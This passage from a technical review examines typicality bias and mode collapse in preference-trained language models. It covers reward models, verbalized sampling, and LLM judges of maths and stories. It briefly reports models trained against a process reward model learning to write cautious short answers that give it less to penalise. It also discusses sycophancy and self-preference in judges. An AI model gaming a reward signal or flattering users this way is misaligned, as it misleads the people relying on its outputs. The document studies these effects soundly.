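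π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When α is positive, the exponent exceeds 1, so training widens the probability ratio between equally good answers. Typicality therefore acts as a tie-breaker. If a thousand jokes are about equally funny, r_true barely distinguishes them, and even a small preference for the predictable ones can concentrate the policy on a few. A large difference in true quality can outweigh the typicality term, so the effect should be strongest in creative writing and other tasks with many good answers.

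With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the reference model gives the induction proof ten times as often as the dot picture and the two are equally good, the formula makes the induction proof about five million times as likely as the dot picture.

That number depends on an inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the average log-probability per token, but the derivation applies it to the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all the tokens. For an answer of L tokens, the sum is L times the average. Keeping α in the units in which the regression measured it means dividing by L:

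π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/(βL)) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

For two answers of equal length and quality that start out at ten to one, the corrected exponent has the following effect when α = 0.57 and β = 0.1.

| Length of answer | Exponent | Ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | about 5,000,000 to 1 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | about 19 to 1 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | about 11 to 1 |

So the published formula is right for one-word answers and still gives a noticeable effect for a short joke. For a paragraph or more, the exponent is barely above 1. The mean answer in *HelpSteer* is 497 characters, or roughly 120 tokens, which gives an exponent of about 1.05.

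The ratings rule out the whole-answer version at this value of α. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, each extra token would lower the reward by 0.57. An answer 100 tokens longer than its rival would then start with a reward 57 points lower, and annotators would almost never choose it. In HelpSteer, however, helpfulness had a weak positive correlation with verbosity (0.26).

The bias can still do damage in long answers, because it acts through differences in average predictability. Take two equally good stories and let one be less predictable by 0.3 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural, so each token of the stranger story is about 26% less probable on average.) The reward gap is 0.57 × 0.3, or 0.171. Dividing by a β of 0.1 and taking the exponential gives

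exp(0.171 / 0.1) ≈ 5.5

Training multiplies the odds in favour of the more predictable story by about 5.5 when the gap is 0.3 nats per token, whatever the stories' length. That gap isn't extreme, since the published odds ratio implies that one standard deviation between matched HelpSteer answers is about 0.6 nats per token. A gap of 0.6 would change the odds by a factor of 33. If half of α reflects coherence and other real merits, the factor for a gap of 0.3 falls from 5.5 to about 2.4. With β at 0.01 and the full α, the factor for the same gap rises to about 27 million.

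The published version of the theory implies that training sharpens the distribution of answers of any length, as lowering the sampling temperature would. With the correction, the theory implies that training strongly sharpens the distribution of very short answers but only moderately disfavours long answers that are unpredictable throughout. An original story told in ordinary sentences might be penalised very little, since a surprising premise may affect only a few of its tokens.

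The mismatch appears in the third version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, dated 10 October 2025. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* repeats that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse and does not indicate any change to the derivation. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) restate the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* without raising the issue of units, and no published reply seems to address it.

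### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The paper is named after a prompting method, verbalized sampling, which works reasonably well whether or not the paper's theory is right. Instead of asking for one joke, a user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. The prompt can also request answers below a certain probability, and in tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering that threshold produced more varied results.

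Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, drawing 30 responses per prompt. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between vectors representing the meaning of each response. Responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when the model was asked for one answer at a time.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
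| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain request for several accounted for 28.8 of the 32.5 points, and asking for probabilities as well added the other 3.7. People also rated the diversity of pairs of outputs on a four-point scale. Jokes rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and to 3.01 with probabilities, while stories rose only from 2.74 to 2.76 with a plain list but reached 3.06 with probabilities.

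*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities and left the method out of its main experiments because it did about as well as or worse than simply requesting all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage when asked to generate up to 100 answers and 87.2% with a version that asked for probabilities. A small Llama model reached 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

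The evidence on quality comes mainly from an LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its scores for poems were about the same as with other prompts, though the basic method lowered quality somewhat in smaller models. The paper also reports a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, but this matches the rise in human-rated diversity for poems, from 1.90 to 2.39, so it doesn't show that people liked the poems better.

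### What the prompt reveals about the cause

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so if a prompt can get a model to tell varied jokes when it otherwise repeats one, training has not erased the others. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that a model asked directly for a US state answered California 95% of the time. When they instead had Claude 4 Sonnet list states with probabilities and averaged ten attempts, the probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text used for pretraining.

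However, the prompt's success is weak evidence about why the model collapsed. The paper's proof starts with a model that always gives its most likely output. Such a model can give only one joke when asked for a joke, but when asked for a distribution, it can list many jokes and their probabilities in a single output. This works equally well whether the collapse came from biased labels, the KL objective or a narrow set of training examples. The proof also shows only that such an output could reproduce the base model's distribution. The accuracy of a given model's stated probabilities has to be tested empirically.

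An experiment on public checkpoints from successive stages of Tulu 3's training gives more direct evidence about the cause. The base model's diversity on the poem task was 45.4%. Under direct prompting, diversity was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and 10.8% after DPO on preference data. About 70% of the loss therefore happened before the model had trained on any preference comparisons, though some of the base model's variety may have been worthless rambling. DPO then roughly halved the remaining diversity, which is consistent with a typicality bias in the preference data, but also with annotators correctly rejecting bad poems.

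Training on human text doesn't always make a model's answers less varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small chat models with human survey responses and with human solutions to programming problems. They measured how often two answers from a model matched or resembled each other, then divided this by the same figure for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On the surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some output was more varied than the human solutions. Further supervised training on human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. These results don't contradict the typicality formula, because they compare the models with people rather than with the base model, but they show that lack of variety depends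 on the task and on what the model has been trained to imitate.

The paper's sample stories show how hard it is to infer a cause from a model's outputs. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the model wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists Elara among the names Google's Gemma models use most, and Elias among those other models use most. It also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Such a habit can arise without annotators preferring familiar text. Elara is also a rare name outside chatbot fiction, so a bias towards text to which a base model assigns the highest probability does not obviously explain its use.

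## Reward models tested directly: common words and familiar model styles

The HelpSteer regression used people's ratings, so it doesn't show what a reward model learns from them. A reward model might not pick up a weak preference for familiar text in those ratings. It might also prefer familiar text even if no annotator does, because developers build it from a language model trained mostly to predict text. To find out, researchers have to score answers with the reward models themselves.

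### Every possible one-word answer

One-word answers are short enough to test exhaustively. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those based on Google's Gemma 2 had 256,000. The researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

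To test whether common words scored higher, they regressed the scores on the logarithm of each word's frequency in English. Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could by itself make common words score higher, so they ran a second regression that adjusted for each word's emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant positive slope for frequency.

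| Question | Frequency alone | Adjusted for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The adjustment removed most of the effect for "best", but the effect persisted for "worst", where the general popularity of positive words would work against it. The counts also look fragile. "Best" and "greatest" had very similar scores in every model, yet their adjusted counts are 2 and 5, so several models must be close to the significance threshold. The ten models also come from only five developers and two base families, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

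The paper plots the slopes but does not state their values or the share of the variation in scores that word frequency explains. With a large enough set of words, even a tiny slope is statistically significant.

The regression also doesn't hold quality constant. For the question about the worst thing ever, "war" is both a more common word than "mildew" and a better answer. If people talk most about the things that matter most to them, even a perfect reward model would show some link between word frequency and score.

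The same paper contains data that could distinguish between the two explanations. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts, which gives a human ranking of about 7,500 items. The reward models' rankings agreed with it only moderately (an average rank correlation of 0.29). Some of the largest disagreements involve very familiar words. People put "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the models ranked both around 320th on average. One reward model's top item was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. But these examples are hand-picked extremes, and the paper doesn't run the proper test, which would check whether reward models overrate common items relative to the human ranking.

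Rare words can also score highly. One small Gemma-based model ranked "felicity" above lower-case "love" and put "sonder" in its top ten. The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The word also scored well as an answer when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so its high score may be a quirk rather than a sign that the model rewards good unusual answers.

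### From one word to a whole answer

A preference for common words in one-word answers may not carry over to longer ones. An explanation of photosynthesis, for example, would be worse if it replaced "chloroplast" with a more common word. A word's frequency also differs from how typical it is as an answer, which depends on the prompt. "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the most likely replies from Gemma's base models to the question about the greatest thing ever, but neither was near the top of the reward models' lists.

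Nobody can score every possible sentence, so Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring ones using the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm. It starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them, using the reward model's gradients to find swaps that raise the score. The published results are for the small Gemma-based model. For the "greatest" question, they found "** LIFE." (the asterisks are formatting marks), which scored 9.4, while "love" scored 4.3. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into a predicted probability of more than 99% that people would choose the first answer.

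Longer searches produced stranger text. One started from a sensible reply saying that the best thing ever is subjective, and ended with an ungrammatical string that included "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". A language model would assign such text a very low probability, so this reward model's scores don't rise steadily with typicality. However, the search looks for extreme scores, and the high ones it finds are mostly answers that the reward model overrates, so it can't show whether the average unusual answer scores too low. The researchers also did not test frequency in longer answers.

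An older benchmark does use whole answers in which the familiar one is worse. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", a preference for commonly seen material over a reply that follows the prompt. A prompt might ask for a proverb with a new ending, and the bad answer would give the usual one. The test has 24 items, but half are the same pairs in reverse order, which makes no difference to a model that scores each answer separately. Of the 12 distinct pairs, four reward models got 4, 6, 11 and 11 right. When Park and colleagues trained one of the two best models on data meant to reduce biases of this kind, its score fell from 11 to 7. Reward models evidently differ a lot on this, but 12 pairs are too few to say how common the bias is.

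### What a reward model inherits from its base model

The 2025 study suggests that the frequency effect could carry over from the base model, which has learned to give common words high probability. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, found that another kind of word preference does carry over from the base model.

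The follow-up used 54 versions of the questions and two lists of words, one about individual achievement ("success", "skills") and one about relationships ("love", "friends"). On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked the relationship words higher. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

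They then trained their own reward models from both bases, with the same preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both with that much data.

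So a reward model can have preferences that its annotators never expressed. If it generally prefers text to which the base model assigns high probability, this would affect the policy in the same way as biased ratings, even with impartial annotators.

The follow-up doesn't show that this happens. It compares Llama with Gemma, so any preference for common words that the two families share would cancel out.

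### Text that one language model finds familiar

*One Bias After Another*, by Stanford researchers, tests reward models on ordinary chatbot answers. It uses 2,400 prompts from real users, each with two answers written by a range of language models. Five reward models scored the 4,800 answers. Four are recent, and the fifth, from 2023, is based on an older network called DeBERTa.

The question is whether a reward model favours text in the style of a particular language model. Raw log-probability can't answer that, since a plain, predictable answer is probable under every language model. The researchers therefore computed each answer's average log-probability per byte under ten language models. For each of the ten, they subtracted the median of the other nine:

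relative familiarity to model m = s_m(y) − median of s(y) over the other models

Here s is the log-probability per byte. The following invented example uses a model A and a panel of three others.

| Answer | Model A | Other models | Median | Relative familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction proof, in A's usual phrasing | −0.50 | −0.55, −0.60, −0.65 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| Dot picture, in A's usual phrasing | −0.90 | −0.95, −1.00, −1.05 | −1.00 | +0.10 |
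| Induction proof, in another model's phrasing | −0.65 | −0.50, −0.55, −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.10 |

The dot picture is much less predictable than the first induction proof, but both score +0.10. A reward model could penalise every dot picture heavily and this measure would not detect it. The subtraction removes general typicality, so the study does not test for a general typicality bias.

For each reward model, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the relative familiarity to each of the ten language models. These correlations were weak, with an average absolute value of 0.08 to 0.12, though individual values ranged from −0.23 to +0.37. The table shows six of the ten styles.

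| Style | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

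The squared correlation roughly measures the share of variation in reward ranks that is associated with style. This share is about 1% for a typical pair and 14% for the pair with the largest correlation.

Three of the reward models gave lower scores to text in a familiar style, measured as text that was especially probable under Llama 2 7B, while DeBERTa gave it higher scores. The reward models are therefore sensitive to particular styles rather than uniformly penalising novelty.

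The mixture of signs is not evidence against a general typicality bias, however, because the measure more or less guarantees a mixture, even for a reward model that strongly favours predictable text. An answer that is unusually familiar to one model in the panel is by definition less familiar to others. If the researchers had subtracted the mean of the other nine, the ten relative values for each answer would add up to exactly zero, and so would their covariances with the reward, so they could not all be positive. The researchers used the median, so this is only approximately true, but across the full results 25 of the 50 correlations are positive and 25 are negative.

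The researchers could have tested general typicality by correlating rewards with the panel median that they subtracted, but quality, which they didn't hold fixed, would still have been a confound. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5 7B and lower scores, some very slightly, to text that was relatively probable under the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B. The reward models may have learned to penalise the small model's style. But text that is probable under a very small model may also simply be worse, in which case the lower scores were justified.

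There is only weak evidence that reward models favour the style of their own base model, as they should if they inherited its stylistic preferences. Skywork's two 8B reward models share a training pipeline but have different bases, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their correlations with Llama 3.1's style are nearly the same (0.19 and 0.17), as are their correlations with Qwen3's (0.08 and 0.06). This may be because the Skywork models were trained on far more preference data than those in the inheritance experiments. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports a training set of 26 million comparisons, over 300 times the 77,000 that left a lasting gap between Llama and Gemma.

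### Trying to remove the bias

*One Bias After Another* describes a way to correct simpler biases without retraining the reward model. To correct for length, the researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "length direction". Before scoring each new answer, they removed the part of its activations that lay along this direction. AllenAI's reward model had preferred a long correct solution to a shorter wrong one only 56% of the time. The correction raised this to 76% and barely changed the model's accuracy on short correct solutions.

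The paper counts style among the biases that resist this correction, but it doesn't report correcting for style and measuring the rewards again. Instead, it tests whether a linear classifier can detect style in the activations. The researchers trained a classifier, removed the direction it used, and trained another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.85. The second scored about 0.54 in four of the five reward models and 0.62 in the fifth.

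Those second scores are close to those for expressions of uncertainty (0.52 to 0.56), which the paper counts as correctable. Style was harder to detect to begin with, but removing one direction eliminated most of what the classifier could detect. Many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of these activations, so if a linear classifier can no longer detect style, the score can depend on it very little. The claim that style resists linear correction therefore needs a more direct test.

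A correction could still do too much harm if the same direction also carries information about quality. The researchers found this with sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction from Skywork's Llama-based model cut its agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 31% to 18%. It also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 36% to 16% on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

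Wang and colleagues corrected the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affected a reward model's performance on a benchmark, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. They targeted length and formatting, not the style of any particular language model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the correct answer had those features. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

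In principle, the method works for any bias that a benchmark can measure. Using it against a novelty penalty would require answer pairs in which the more novel answer is known to be at least as good.

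## Judges of maths solutions and short stories: predictability with quality held fixed

Mathematics is the most promising source of answers that differ in novelty but not in quality, because anyone can check a final answer against a key. If a judge rejects correct solutions more often when their wording is hard to predict, wrong answers can't be the reason. Short stories have no key, and holding their quality fixed has proved very difficult. Most studies in both areas test LLM judges, so their results apply to trained reward models only by analogy.

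### Maths critics and predictable solutions

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, studied critics, which are LLM judges that read a maths solution, comment on its steps and declare it correct or wrong. Three small chat models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2 families, first solved problems from the public MATH test set. The researchers assembled 630 sets of three solutions to the same problem, one from each model, that all reached the same final answer. That answer was right in half the sets. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions, including its own.

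The first figure in each table cell is the share of correct solutions the critic rejected, and the second is the share of wrong solutions it accepted.

| Critic | Llama's solutions | Mistral's solutions | Qwen's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% / 45% | 52% / 22% | 26% / 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 7% / 88% | 5% / 91% | 4% / 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | 17% / 52% | 31% / 33% | 6% / 72% |

On the same problems, the Llama critic rejected 52% of Mistral's correct solutions and 26% of Qwen's. The Mistral critic accepted nearly everything.

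Tian and colleagues summarise each cell with a bias index:

bias index = share of wrong solutions accepted − share of correct solutions rejected

The index measures how readily a critic labels solutions correct, whether or not they are. It runs from −1, for a critic that rejects everything, to +1, for one that accepts everything, and a critic that decided by coin toss would score zero. Qwen's index was 0.66 on its own solutions and 0.03 on Mistral's.

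The researchers measured predictability by perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so less typical solutions have higher perplexity. They sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity under the critic and calculated the index for each group. For all three critics, the index fell as perplexity rose, a statistically significant trend. The index combines separate error rates for correct and wrong solutions, so the trend can't arise just because high-perplexity solutions are more often wrong.

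It could still arise in other ways. The ten groups mix different problems, and a critic might be more suspicious of solutions to hard problems, while those solutions may also be less predictable. The sets of three would allow a comparison within each problem, but the paper doesn't report one. Two solutions with the same right answer can also differ in the quality of their working. To limit this, the researchers discarded every solution on which the answer key disagreed with a large process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. This probably removed some right answers reached by bad reasoning, but it also removed any sound argument that the reward model rejected for being unusual.

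The result is decent evidence of typicality bias in these critics. It is weaker evidence of how they score novel mathematics, since the three models may well have used the same methods and differed mainly in wording and layout.

### Training a critic to accept less predictable solutions

One possible remedy is to train the critic against the answer key, which Tian and colleagues did with GRPO. In this reinforcement-learning method, the critic writes several critiques of the same solution (five here), and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The Qwen critic's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, but it also rejected 55% of Mistral's correct solutions, up from 31%, and 35% of its own, up from 6%. The gap between the two rejection rates narrowed only from 25 to 20 percentage points.

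Their modified version changes how much each critique counts in training:

weight if the critique accepts = perplexity of the solution / average perplexity of accepted solutions

weight if the critique rejects = average perplexity of rejected solutions / perplexity of the solution

The method calculates these averages separately for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose both averages are 3. For a solution with a perplexity of 4, a critique that accepts it gets a weight of 1.33 and one that rejects it gets 0.75. For a more predictable solution with a perplexity of 2, the weights are 0.67 and 1.5. The weights multiply penalties as well as rewards, so the critic also gets a stronger correction when it wrongly accepts an unpredictable solution. The method makes the critic learn more from the verdicts it rarely gives, but doesn't reward unpredictability itself.

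With this method and a training loss that counts correct and wrong solutions equally, the Qwen critic reached 80% accuracy. It rejected 34% of Mistral's correct solutions and 25% of its own, a gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 24 before training and 20 after standard GRPO. The Llama critic also became more accurate and more balanced than under standard GRPO. The Mistral critic's accuracy hardly changed, and ordinary supervised training produced better balance.

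### Correct solutions by unusual methods

The proof by dots and the induction proof use different methods, and perplexity is a poor measure of that difference. No published test seems to compare the scores a process reward model gives to standard and unusual methods that both solve the same problem. Research on these models mostly deals with wrong steps that they accept.

Work on that problem could make reward models treat unusual methods worse. To teach a reward model to reject bad steps, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from a solution and labelled them as wrong continuations of its earlier part. This expanded their training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. They acknowledge that such a step may be true but come too early, as when the final root of a quadratic appears before the simplifications. But someone who spots a root by inspection and then verifies it writes a solution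 in that order, and a model trained this way might mark it down.

Explicit instructions can have a similar effect. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) includes a checking prompt that forbids speculative phrases such as "let us assume". Applied literally, that rule would exclude many proofs by contradiction. The paper also found that models trained against a process reward model learned to write cautious analyses and short answers, which gave the reward model less to penalise, but the models still got problems wrong.

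*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) provides the best available material for a direct test. Its dataset has 435 proofs that language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof out of 7, using a marking scheme, but were told to credit valid methods that the scheme didn't anticipate. LLM judges then marked the same proofs under different instructions.

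A judge based on OpenAI's o3 model matched the experts' marks almost exactly on average when its instructions allowed alternative methods. When they penalised any departure from the marking scheme, its marks were too low by an average of 0.30 points across all the proofs. If the strict instructions had affected only proofs that used unexpected methods, and these were a tenth of the total, each would have lost about 3 points out of 7. The paper doesn't report how the loss was distributed.

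The strict instruction brought two weaker judges, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, closer to the experts' marks, because they were too generous without it. A developer who chose instructions by overall accuracy could therefore end up penalising unusual proofs.

The researchers inspected the largest errors of their best judge and found that overmarking and undermarking were about equally common. The judge sometimes rewarded proofs that copied the structure of the marking scheme even though their central claims were false. It undermarked others by counting one flaw twice or demanding too much detail. The paper doesn't list unfamiliar methods among the usual causes.

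To complete the test, someone would have to label which proofs use a new method and compare the judge's errors on those with its errors on the rest. Hou and colleagues have published criteria that could help with the labelling. They count a correct solution as novel if, for example, it uses geometry where the reference solutions use algebra. They also count one that is much simpler or more complex than the references, so some proofs would qualify only because they are long-winded.

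### Story judges before and after post-training

Post-training, the series of steps that turns a model which only predicts text into a chatbot, tends to make the model's writing more predictable. It might also make the model favour predictable writing when used as a judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini tested this in September 2026 with two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. OLMo-2 has four copies: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one after DPO, and a final one after reinforcement learning. Zephyr has three and ends with DPO.

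Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured surprise, which is the logarithm of perplexity, under the base model of the other family. Each copy also acted as a judge of 200 pairs of stories by the other family. It read both stories, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each one as the better story, averaged over both orders of presentation. They then fitted a regression:

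probability of picking x = a + b · (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c · (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is equal. The last two columns come from a check that each judge could tell a story from a copy with its words shuffled.

| Model | Surprise of its own stories | Slope b for "better" | Picks real story as "better" | Picks real story as "more creative" |
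|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Both families changed clearly as writers, but as judges they hardly shifted towards predictable stories. OLMo-2's slope became more negative by 0.012 between the base and final models. The two stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, so the final judge's preference for the more predictable story was only about half a percentage point stronger than the base model's. No trained judge's estimated preference grew by as much as one percentage point, and Zephyr's final judge shifted towards the less predictable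 story.

These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten prompts. The upper end of the 95% range for growth in the preference for predictable stories is 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gap in surprise, which is about twice the average gap. OLMo-2's base judge favoured the predictable story by about 2.3 points on an average pair, so the data don't rule out a doubling of that preference.

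The pairs also confound predictability with training stage, because each pair contains stories from different stages, and stories from later stages are usually more predictable. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for stage, the slopes for OLMo-2's last two judges changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. They therefore draw no conclusion about which kind of story any judge prefers, and report only that they found no growth in a preference for predictable stories.

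### Asking which story is more creative

All seven judges passed the scrambling check when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models still passed, but every trained judge failed. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and most of the other trained judges tended to pick whichever text came first.

Nik Khah and Bahreini think that Zephyr's SFT judge took "creative" to mean unusual, whether or not the text was any good. A developer who used such a judge as a reward would be rewarding nonsense, which is the reverse of a novelty penalty. The judge's choices between real stories were less absurd. For instance, it preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence.

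The prompt for "better" had a grammatical mistake ("The more better response is"), but both SFT judges also passed with correct wording, so the change of criterion explains the failure. Judging prompts that list creativity among several criteria may not have this problem, because they also include quality.

Post-training also strengthened some known biases. When asked about creativity, judges in both families favoured longer stories more strongly after training, and their verdicts depended more on which story came first.

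These are small, fairly old models from only two families. Some stories stopped mid-sentence because the researchers limited their length. More importantly for reward models, the judges answered a question in a prompt. The DPO models also contain an implicit reward, but the study didn't test whether it favours predictable stories.

### A preference in finished models

Other studies do find that LLM judges favour predictable text. They test finished models, without comparing them with earlier stages of training.

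*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) started from the observation that some models overrate their own answers. It used 33,000 chatbot conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

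To find out why, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often people and judges chose the first one. Most of the judges they could measure, including several Llama models, favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, though at least one, StableLM, did not. They couldn't measure GPT-4 because the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity aren't available. The pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, so predictability may explain much of what looks like self-preference.

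However, human choices are an imperfect control for quality because people sometimes pick the worse answer. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 70% of some group of pairs. A perfect judge picks it in 70% of them, while people who choose wrongly 20% of the time pick it in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The perfect judge would then seem to favour predictable text by 8 percentage points more than people do, only because it makes fewer mistakes. The judges in the 2024 study were probably far from perfect, but noise in the human votes could still explain part of their apparent bias.

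*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) handles quality more carefully. Four families of open models judged one another's answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw answers it had written itself. The simplest measure of favouritism, how much higher a judge rates its own family's answers than other families' answers, correlated with answer quality at 0.95 across the four families. By this measure Qwen, whose answers were the best, favoured its family by 16 points, and Yi, whose answers were the worst, did not favour its family at all.

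The researchers therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers to hold quality constant. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each showed favouritism of 7.6 points, and the four families averaged 6.7.

Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, by an average of 0.69 nats per token. When the researchers added predictability to a regression that already adjusted for quality, style and length, the family effect fell by 61%. An increase of one standard deviation in predictability multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.15. That is smaller than the 1.42 in HelpSteer's human ratings, though the data and controls differ. Awuni and colleagues caution that the 61% drop is a statistical association and that a proper test would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

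*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from Reddit with 100 by five recent language models. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the AI stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for novelty and the human stories 4.20. Human readers gave the two groups similar averages (3.18 and 3.03). On all 11 qualities tested, including originality and surprise, the judge's scores fell as perplexity rose. Human ratings on most qualities also fell slightly as perplexity rose.

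Some of that pattern probably reflects the difference between human and AI stories, since the judge scored the human ones lower for whatever reason. Among the AI stories alone, higher perplexity went with very slightly higher scores. So many scores were perfect that there was little variation to explain, but the result is consistent with the weak effects in the OLMo-2 and Zephyr study, where language models wrote all the stories.

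### How a preference can exist without having grown

The 2024 study and the Reddit comparison measure how much finished judges favour predictable text, while the OLMo-2 and Zephyr study measures how much that preference changed during post-training. A model could acquire the preference during pretraining, while learning to predict text, and keep it through post-training.

A judge's preference for predictable stories may come from its base model rather than from post-training. On an average pair of stories, OLMo-2's final judge favoured the more predictable one by about 2.8 percentage points. A researcher who tested only that model might attribute the preference to post-training, but the base model already favoured the more predictable story by about 2.3 points. This example is only illustrative, because the final model's slope is statistically compatible with zero. Zephyr's base model had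 no such preference, so the explanation may not apply to every model family.

Post-training can also change a judge's preferences. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that a judge's post-training data can affect how much it favours its own answers, and the modified GRPO reduced the maths critics' bias. Whether a preference grows, shrinks or stays the same presumably depends on the training examples and rewards. For someone choosing a reward, the finished judge's preference matters more than its origin.

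### Why equally good stories are hard to produce

To measure a judge's preference properly, researchers need pairs of equally good stories by the same writer that differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of producing such pairs with Zephyr's final model.

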